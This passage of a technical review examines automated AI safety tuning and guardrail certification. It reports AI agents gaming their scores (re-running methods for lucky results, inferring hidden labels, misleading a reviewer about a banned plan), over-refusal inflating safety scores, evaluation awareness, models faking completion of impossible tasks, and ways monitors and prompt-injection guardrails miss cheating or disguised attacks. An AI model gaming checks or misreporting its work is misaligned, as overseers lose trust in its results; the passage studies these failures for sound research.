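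- **Hidden test questions.** The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and saw only overall scores.
- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents knew that a further benchmark would test their methods, but not which one, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.
- **Behavioural audits.** Petri, an open-source tool, has one model improvise conversations that might provoke bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs.

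For the Petri audits and the tests on larger models, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score. That choice therefore used the held-out benchmark but not Petri.

### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and improved the Petri ratings for almost every failure and conversation length.

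The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This optimiser's curse doesn't explain the Petri results, which weren't used to choose the methods.

The comparison with people is less informative. The team asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, but the people couldn't test and revise theirs. Anthropic's summary says the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The summary also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

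The capability checks were also looser than they may sound. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 test prompts, that requires a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points, whereas an ordinary significance test would require only about 9 or 10. Nothing in a search that maximises safety scores favours preserving more capability than the check requires. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that the reported methods preserve general capability. The current version says they "largely" preserve it, which fits the figures better.

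Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher benchmark score meant a safer model. For two failures, they ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different places on the leaderboard.

| Method's place among accepted methods | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
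| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score, but its audit rating was significantly worse than the untrained model's. A small benchmark gain can therefore hide real harm. Audit ratings hardly changed from the middle of the leaderboard to the top. Higher benchmark scores may have stopped reflecting greater safety, or small models may not be able to get much safer with 30 minutes of training. The ratings may also have kept improving, but too slowly to detect with only four methods.

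### Does one benchmark suffice?

The researchers tested whether they needed several benchmarks by running a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two others from the usual set. The negative figure means the model became easier to attack on that benchmark.

The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. They then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised. For all three winners, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

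A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The check required models to comply with 58% of harmless requests, and the worst complied with only 6%.

Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will lead to general improvements. Adding more jailbreak tests wouldn't prevent over-refusal, though, unless some of them included harmless requests.

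### How often did the agents cheat?

After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged record in full. This process identified 39 methods (2.4%) as cheating, some in more than one way.

| What the agent did | Methods | Any in the top three? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score | 26 | One |
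| Built training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 | None |
| Tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan | 8 | None |

None of the 39 became the reported method for its failure, and the only one to reach a top three was a re-run of a method that already worked well.

A random search can also benefit from lucky scores, but an agent that recognises the noise can exploit it deliberately. One agent described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The best of ten independent evaluations of the same model will, on average, be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Averaging all the scores of an unchanged method would remove this advantage.

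The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 reviewed only records that the first pass had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find cases the first pass had missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

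The monitor could also miss cheating that no single record reveals. If five agents each re-run a colleague's method once, each may appear to be doing ordinary replication, even though together they have had five chances at a lucky score. Because the monitor worked only after the run, a lucky score could already have influenced what other agents tried next.

An agent can propose a misleading method without breaking any rules. If it honestly proposes a training method that happens to make a model refuse more, there is no cheating to detect, and only a better measurement will expose the problem.

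### Using a weaker model to tune a stronger one

AI companies may eventually want a current model to align its more capable successor. As an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

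The agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

In this experiment the agent optimised the Petri audit score directly. The 65% is therefore the best of more than 50 results on that audit, without the independent check that Petri provided in the main study. It also covers only ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the company's full alignment training, as the researchers point out.

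#### Evaluation awareness

The team rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness can raise a safety score without making the model safer. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a share $h$ of conversations that it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the audit conversations, then

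$$\text{measured harm} = (1-r)\,h$$

If one training method reduces $h$ from 20% to 14% and leaves $r$ at zero, the audit result is 14%, compared with 10% for a method that leaves $h$ at 20% but raises $r$ to one half. A search would choose the second model even though it behaves worse in real use. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selecting for good behaviour in tests also selects for anything that produces good behaviour only in tests.

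The check used a judge that rated visible signs of test awareness from 1 (none) to 10 (the model says, unprompted, that someone is testing it and explains how it knows). A model that recognised tests but gave no sign of it would score 1 and pass.

#### Over-refusal

Chen and colleagues used a similar set-up on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, twelve agents spent a week improving ten safety dimensions at once. The geometric mean would have been zero whenever a single dimension failed to improve, so the researchers replaced it with

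$$\frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i\,:\,c_i>0} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions that improved.

This formula can also give a method a higher score for making a dimension worse than for improving it slightly. If nine dimensions improve by 40% and the tenth by 1%, the score is 27.7%. If the tenth gets worse instead, the formula leaves it out of the product and the score rises to 36%. The team separately rejected methods that made any dimension significantly worse, but this still allows small declines. There is little sign that the agents benefited from this flaw in practice, since nine of the ten best accepted methods for the 32-billion-parameter model improved every dimension.

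Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. It contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller of the two models. Here are some of the results for the best method that passed every check and the highest-scoring one that failed:

| | Best accepted method | Highest-scoring rejected method |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Gap closed on harmful uplift (help with dangerous tasks) | 9.4% | 43.2% |
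| Gap closed on sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Gap closed on child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Over-refusal rating (untrained model: 1.011) | 1.047 | 1.871 |

Without the over-refusal check, the search would have returned a model with more than twice the safety score that was also much less willing to help with harmless requests. The check rejected a method if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 1.024, and the winner's was exactly 1.024. For the larger model, the winner passed by 0.001. When a search submits hundreds of candidates, some that refuse slightly too much will pass by luck, and a high safety score makes them likely winners.

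### Shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted

An earlier experiment gave agents a task with a single clear measure of success and still produced a range of unexpected shortcuts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

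$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

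The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
- On programming, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
- They trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
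- They used changes in the reported score to infer some of the hidden answers.

None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. With more generous limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used these shortcuts.

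Testing on harder questions from the same field didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test sets, probably because those sets contained the same patterns. This is a reason to be cautious about any held-out evaluation built in the same way as the original test.

Testing methods on different tasks was more revealing. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and programming. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse.

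A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system found a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it was one that had scored 0.78, while the winning method had scored 0.97. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the winning method would work at that scale.

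Chen and colleagues' later study closed some of these loopholes. Its agents submitted trained models, so they couldn't vary individual answers to work out the hidden labels, and they had to improve their scores on several benchmarks at once. They could still repeat runs in the hope of a lucky score, and this became the most common form of cheating that the monitor found.

### When the agent writes its own tests

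*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that is closer to a conventional tuner. The agent uses standard fine-tuning and chooses familiar settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the mix of harmful, harmless and general examples. But it also generates the safety data for training and testing.

The agent starts with one example of unsafe behaviour and proposes categories of requests that might cause similar failures. It then creates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each category, and sets aside some categories that differ from the training data for a final test. Over 30 rounds it adjusts the settings, aiming for a failure rate below 5% on harmful requests, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few false alarms as possible on harmless requests.

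On the agent's own final test for sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, the failure rate was 5.3%, with 1.1% false alarms. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%, which is a substantial improvement but still about eight times the rate on the agent's own test. The tests differ in difficulty and format, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the agent. Still, a test that the agent builds from its own ideas can't include kinds of failure it didn't think of.

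The measurements were also too imprecise to check the capability limit reliably. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had an uncertainty of 2.5 points, so a drop of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

The results for another model show why automated tuning is still attractive. When Zhang and colleagues applied hand-tuned settings that suited Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training data to general examples, but it reduced the sycophancy failure rate by only a little over two points.

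### What if nobody can check the result?

On an optimistic reading, agents can already fix safety problems that people know how to measure, and the remaining work is to build better measurements. Chen and colleagues consider their task comparatively safe to automate because methods are judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues more broadly that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. But he also thinks that at least some alignment research may be especially difficult to evaluate.

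*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches how to align the next, and people use the results to decide whether the new system is safe to deploy. The paper warns that this research could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal).

The problem cases are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how well an honesty benchmark predicts a more capable model's behaviour in real use. Deploying the model to find out is unsafe because it could cause a disaster.

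If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to reviewers, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 of the 100. If training then removes exactly the kinds of error they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. Reviewers with the same abilities would catch only 9 of those 26.

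The training still helps in this example, because 17 errors get past the reviewers instead of 26. But reviewers may trust the cleaner work too much. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and to produce more research than people can carefully review, and either could outweigh the improvement.

Combining many results can also mislead, even if each result is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies look for signs of it, and each has a 50% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption and would find nothing even if the model were scheming. Then the probability is about 0.6%, roughly 50 times higher. Agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions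 too. In Chen and colleagues' main study, the agents, the code reviewer, the auditor and the judge were all versions of Claude.

The problem gets worse once agents also design the measurements. Bowkis and colleagues expect this at a later stage of automation, and warn that a hidden flaw in a metric designed by an agent would affect all the research that optimises it. A3 writes its own tests, a modest early case that Zhang and colleagues could check against independent benchmarks.

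The three Anthropic studies don't refute this argument, because researchers could check the results. They do offer some support for it. Wen and colleagues had correct labels and a single objective measure, and their agents still found shortcuts that nobody had predicted. The team could recognise those shortcuts because it knew what a real solution should look like, but reviewers of fuzzier research may not know that.

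Benchmarks still depend on human judgement. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and they approved each benchmark after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses. The earlier version of the study said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but the current version refers to "pre-specified" evaluations.

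No one yet knows how serious the problem is in practice. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from AI developers showing that current models often misrepresent their work when a task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can usually catch such behaviour today, and these figures don't show how often subtle errors would survive in a large body of alignment research. To measure that, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, also using an agent, tries to find them. The organisers would know how many errors the papers contained, so they could count those the second team missed.

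## What can a statistical certificate promise about the chosen configuration?

If people agree on what counts as a failure and can collect labelled examples of it, a team can issue a risk certificate along with the chosen configuration's score. The certificate is a statement that the configuration's failure rate is below a limit, produced by a method with a known chance of being wrong.

The team chooses two numbers before testing: the failure rate it will tolerate, $\alpha$, and the chance it accepts of a false certificate, $\delta$. If $R(c)$ is the true failure rate of configuration $c$ on the kind of cases in the test, the certificate promises that the chosen configuration $\hat{c}$ satisfies

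$$P\big(R(\hat{c}) \leq \alpha\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

The probability comes from the random draw of test cases. If the team repeated the whole procedure on many fresh samples with $\delta = 0.1$, at most one run in ten would return a configuration that fails more often than $\alpha$.

Ordinary tuning methods, such as grid search and Bayesian optimisation, give no statistical guarantee about the configuration they choose. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, call these methods "best-effort" because they return whatever scored best and ignore the uncertainty in the scores. A certified method returns every configuration it can show to be below the limit, and sometimes there are none.

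### Learn-then-Test

The usual method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It starts by assuming that every configuration is unsafe, then looks for evidence against that assumption. Suppose a guardrail misses $k$ of $m$ test attacks. Its p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer misses if the true missed-attack rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

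If the team tests $N$ configurations, the method applies the Bonferroni correction and certifies those with $p \leq \delta/N$. Without the correction, each of 20 slightly unsafe guardrails would have up to a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes could reach 88% if the tests were independent. With it, the chance that at least one unsafe guardrail passes is at most 10%, even if all 20 are tested on the same attacks.

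For example, with 100 attacks and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set to 0.1, a team testing a single guardrail can certify it with up to 5 misses. In a pool of 20, a guardrail can have at most 2 misses to be certified. A guardrail with a true missed-attack rate of 5% would meet this stricter limit only about 12% of the time.

The guarantee covers all the certified configurations at once, so the team may use the same data again to pick any of them, such as the one with the highest benign pass rate. Unlike SafeOpt, the method doesn't assume that similar configurations behave similarly. However, it has to run unsafe configurations to reject them, so it can't protect a machine during the trials.

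### How many attacks does a certificate need?

The smallest possible test is one in which the guardrail misses nothing. The p-value is then $(1-\alpha)^m$, so the number of attacks must satisfy

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this gives:

| Configurations tested | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
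| 20 | 51 | 528 | 5,296 |
| 2,500 | 97 | 1,008 | 10,122 |

Going from 20 configurations to 2,500 less than doubles the number of attacks needed, so a team can use a large pool, provided that it fixes the pool before looking at the test data. Making the limit on the failure rate ten times lower, however, requires about ten times as many attacks. For a limit of one failure in a million, a pool of 20 would need about 5.3 million attacks without a single miss.

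If the configurations have a natural order, the team can avoid the correction by using fixed sequence testing. Lowering a filter's threshold can only catch more attacks, so the team can start with the lowest threshold and move up, testing each at the full $\delta$ and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Twenty thresholds could then all pass with 22 attacks instead of 51. The team must choose the order without seeing the test data. A poor order doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it may make the procedure stop too early. The method is harder to use for written prompts because they have no obvious order.

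### Stopping a test early

Learn-then-Test also requires the team to fix the number of test cases in advance. If a guardrail narrowly fails on 100 attacks and the team adds another 100, the guardrail gets a second chance to pass by luck. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) removes this restriction by using a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the team checks the results.

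The team treats each test as a bet. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains this with a roulette wheel. If a player makes money on average, the wheel isn't fair. Here the team bets against the claim that the guardrail misses at least 10% of attacks. Suppose its capital grows by 5% whenever the guardrail blocks an attack and shrinks by 45% whenever it misses one. If the claim is true, the capital doesn't grow on average, because $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$ at a 10% miss rate and a higher rate only lowers the result. The chance that the capital ever reaches ten times the starting amount is then at most one in ten. The team can therefore certify the guardrail as soon as its capital has grown tenfold.

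With these stakes, reaching the target takes 48 blocked attacks in a row, and each miss cancels the gains from about 12 blocked attacks. Larger stakes could reach the target in 22, but a single miss would then lose all the capital. In a pool of 20 guardrails, the capital must grow 200-fold.

Because the evidence remains valid throughout testing, the team can drop weak candidates early and use its remaining tests on promising ones. Zecchin and colleagues report that their method performed as well as the original at selecting prompts and control policies, with a fraction of the testing rounds.

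They also offer a looser guarantee that limits the expected share of unsafe configurations among those returned. Relying on it is risky when a team will deploy only one. If 2 of 20 returned guardrails are unsafe and the team picks the one with the highest benign pass rate, it may well get an unsafe one, because a guardrail that lets more through tends to miss more attacks.

### Certifying guardrail prompts

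*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model and a written prompt. The model reads a message and answers "block" or "allow". Many hosted models don't return a score that a team could compare with a threshold, so the prompt is the main thing left to tune. The aim is to find a prompt with the highest benign pass rate among those whose missed-attack rate is at most $\alpha$.

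They divided each dataset into three parts: 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. Their simpler method, CPS, has three steps:

1. An existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, writes 20 prompts using random samples of the training data.
2. Learn-then-Test checks all 20 on the certification attacks, with $\delta = 0.1$.
3. CPS picks the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the certification data, or reports that it found none.

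CPS can't succeed if none of the 20 prompts is good enough. CRISP, the other method, keeps writing new prompts in response to the certification results. In each of 20 rounds, it can rewrite one certified prompt to allow some harmless messages that the prompt had blocked, and one uncertified prompt to block some attacks that the prompt had missed. All the examples it shows to the rewriting model come from the training data.

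### Why the search can't reuse the certification data freely

With CRISP, the results of earlier certification tests influence later prompts, so the simple correction for $N$ prompts no longer works. In the worst case, the rewriting model would copy the certification attacks that the old prompt missed into the new one. The new prompt would catch all of those attacks but might be no better at catching others.

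Revealing only overall results is safer, but still has a cost. Suppose the search tests 41 prompts, the most that CRISP can try in 20 rounds. Each possible result leads to a different next prompt, so the potential prompts form a branching tree. To be safe whatever branch the search follows, the correction must count every prompt in the tree. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the same formula as before gives:

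| What the search learns after each test | Attacks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all 41 prompts are fixed in advance | 58 |
| Pass or fail | 292 |
| The exact number of misses | About 3,070 |
| Which attacks the prompt missed | No number is enough |

In the last row, each extra attack doubles the number of possible results, but blocking that attack lowers the p-value by only 10%, so the correction grows faster than the p-value shrinks.

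CRISP limits the information the search receives by using a "reusable holdout", a set of test data that can be queried only in restricted ways. Its procedure, Guess-and-Check, first calculates an upper bound on the prompt's missed-attack rate from the training data. If that bound is above $\alpha$, it rejects the prompt without using the certification data. Otherwise it calculates the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If not, it receives a rounded figure, and the requirements for later checks become much stricter. After too many failures, the search has to stop.

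This works because a long run of successful checks has no branches. If all 41 checks succeeded, the last prompt would need about 100 attacks without a miss in both the training and the certification data, far fewer than the 292 in the table.

Restarting CPS with a new pool whenever it finds nothing would be a milder form of the same mistake. After five attempts with $\delta = 0.1$ each, the chance of a false certificate could reach 50%. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) proposes measuring the damage from reuse directly, by choosing one configuration with the test set and another with separate validation data, then comparing their accuracy on the test set. This comparison would estimate the typical damage, whereas Guess-and-Check guarantees a limit.

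### Did the certified prompts hold up?

Jawad and colleagues compared their methods with three prompt optimisers that maximise average accuracy without a limit on missed attacks. The main tests used two prompt injection datasets: BIPIA, where the attacks are hidden in outside text such as a document, and Deepset, where they are in the user's own message. Each entry below gives the missed-attack rate and then the benign pass rate on the final test, in per cent.

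| Method | BIPIA, GPT-4o mini | BIPIA, GPT-5.4 mini | Deepset, GPT-4o mini | Deepset, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60 / 90 | 38 / 93 | 29 / 92 | 35 / 97 |
| ProTeGi | 19 / 80 | 15 / 78 | 7 / 95 | 11 / 99 |
| GEPA | 33 / 90 | 40 / 95 | 16 / 95 | 15 / 100 |
| MIPROv2 | 37 / 88 | 21 / 88 | 29 / 97 | 24 / 99 |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6 / 84 | None found | None found | None found |
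| CRISP, limit 10% | 2 / 58 | 1 / 78 | 2 / 83 | 4 / 94 |
| CPS, limit 20% | 12 / 86 | None found | 5 / 97 | 9 / 99 |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 11 / 86 | 14 / 85 | 13 / 95 | 5 / 99 |
| CPS, limit 30% | 25 / 88 | 17 / 86 | 16 / 96 | 15 / 100 |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 20 / 86 | 18 / 89 | 11 / 96 | 9 / 100 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CPS found no prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP found one in all 12.

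The four failures probably have different causes. Deepset had only 149 certification attacks, so at the 10% limit a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still pass. More data would have made the test less strict. For BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini at the 20% limit, a prompt could miss up to 149 of 903 attacks (16.5%). All 20 prompts must have missed more than that, so the main problem was that GEPA hadn't written a safe enough prompt.

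CRISP succeeded at the 10% limit, but on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini its prompt let through only 58% of harmless messages, compared with 84% for the CPS prompt. One likely reason is that CRISP's certificates usually rely on the bound from the training data, which has only about a third as many attacks as the certification data. On Deepset, with 58 training attacks and a 10% limit, Guess-and-Check allows at most four checks.

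The comparison with the three optimisers is encouraging, but not quite fair. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, CPS at the 20% limit beat ProTeGi on both measures. However, CPS chose from 20 GEPA prompts using the large certification set, while each competitor ran once and used only the training data. Some of the improvement may come from more data and more attempts.

Certification brought no clear gain on two further tasks, in which guardrails check a chatbot's answers for leaks of its confidential instructions or of private information. All three ordinary optimisers also stayed within the 30% limit. For leaked instructions, MIPROv2 missed fewer attacks than CRISP (6% against 8%) and let through more harmless answers (65% against 60%).

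A single test can't show whether the method's guarantee holds 90% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random divisions of BIPIA. With a 20% limit on missed attacks, CRISP found a certified prompt in 49 divisions, and all 49 prompts met the limit. With a 30% limit, it found one in all 50, and all 50 met the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, well below the limits, so the method is more conservative than necessary. The divisions all came from the same collection of messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guarantee holds for other kinds of attack.

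The guarantee for harmless messages is much weaker. For CPS on BIPIA, the theory guarantees with 90% probability that the chosen prompt's benign pass rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's. On the smaller Deepset, the margin is 22 points. All the certified prompts could still be too strict to be useful. Learn-then-Test can certify several error rates at once, so a team could add a limit on false alarms, but Jawad and colleagues leave this for future work.

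### What the certificate doesn't cover

The certificate protects only against mistaking a lucky result for a safe configuration. It applies only to new cases drawn at random from the same source as the certification data.

A change in traffic can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the guardrail misses 2% of plain attacks and 60% of disguised ones. If 10% of the attacks used for certification are disguised, the overall miss rate is 7.8%, so with enough data the guardrail can be certified for a 10% limit. If half of all attacks are later disguised, the miss rate rises to 31%. Attackers who discover the weakness will cause this change. A provider's update to the underlying model can also invalidate the certificate.

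Data preparation can narrow a certificate's scope even before the traffic changes. Jawad and colleagues left out BIPIA texts longer than 2,000 characters, so their certificates don't apply to attacks buried in long documents. One probe in the Gemini filter tests missed 88% of such attacks.

The certificate also doesn't cover harms that nobody listed. For example, the starting prompt for the private-information task instructs the model to allow harmful advice as long as it reveals no personal data. That is sensible for a guardrail meant only to protect personal data, but it means the resulting certificate doesn't cover harmful advice.

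If people or a judge model mislabelled the certification data, the certificate limits disagreement with those labels, not actual failures. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a partial remedy that uses a small set of correct labels to correct for bias in a larger set of machine labels.

Another gap is that the certificate covers only one attempt per attack. To test their prompts against repeated attempts, Jawad and colleagues made many variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, for example by scrambling letters or burying the attack in harmless text. An attack succeeded if the guardrail allowed any of its first $N$ variants.

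MIPROv2's prompt let through 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts, and GEPA's reached 80% within 100. The CRISP prompt with a 10% limit let through at most 7% even after 100 attempts, but it also let through only 58% of harmless messages, compared with 90% for GEPA's. With only 30 attacks, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The attacker also used the same variants against every prompt, whereas a real attacker would learn from each refusal.

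### Estimating failures too rare to count

The limits in these experiments, 10% to 30%, are far higher than anyone would accept for serious harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate much lower rates without millions of tests. The method estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one particular request, since the answer can differ each time.

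They first asked five small open models each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, with no jailbreak. The table compares this with asking once and always taking the model's most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
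| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of this increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 harmless answers to each. The team used a version of StrongREJECT, whose flags were mostly false alarms when people checked them in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then collect $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the unsafe version and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

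$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe model give to an answer, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model gives such answers once in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight $p/q$ of 0.0005, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

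The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the 10,000 ordinary answers they were compared with, and generally matched the rates from those answers, both on harmful requests and in separate tests of sycophancy and invented facts. But 10,000 answers can't confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000, so the much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, were not checked this way.

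The estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. The team had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to real users.

Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case over many requests from the share of test requests whose risk exceeds a threshold. If that share is 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 new requests exceeds the threshold is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. Their predictions worked well on requests they had set aside. However, they had split the rephrased requests at random, so most of the "new" requests were other wordings of questions already in the test. The worst case would be harder to predict for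 unfamiliar questions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies a different kind of rare failure, in which the inputs are random but the model always gives the same output to the same input. It points out that finding one failure doesn't show how probable failures are. An automated attack may quickly find a harmful answer that ordinary users would almost never see.

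Importance sampling gives an estimate, not a certificate. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low in most runs if the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model sometimes produces. A search that used these estimates as its score would tend to favour configurations whose estimates are too low for this reason. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a team tuning prompts for a hosted model doesn't have.

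## How can divergence be noticed and the search held back?

A certificate comes at the end of a search. To find out earlier that a search has gone wrong, a team can measure the leading configuration in a second way while the search runs and plot both results. The second measure usually costs more per case, since otherwise it could serve as the score, and it should come from a different source. For a filter, outside testers could write new attacks. The figures in this example are invented:

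| Trials so far | Missed attacks, tuning set | Missed attacks, independent check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
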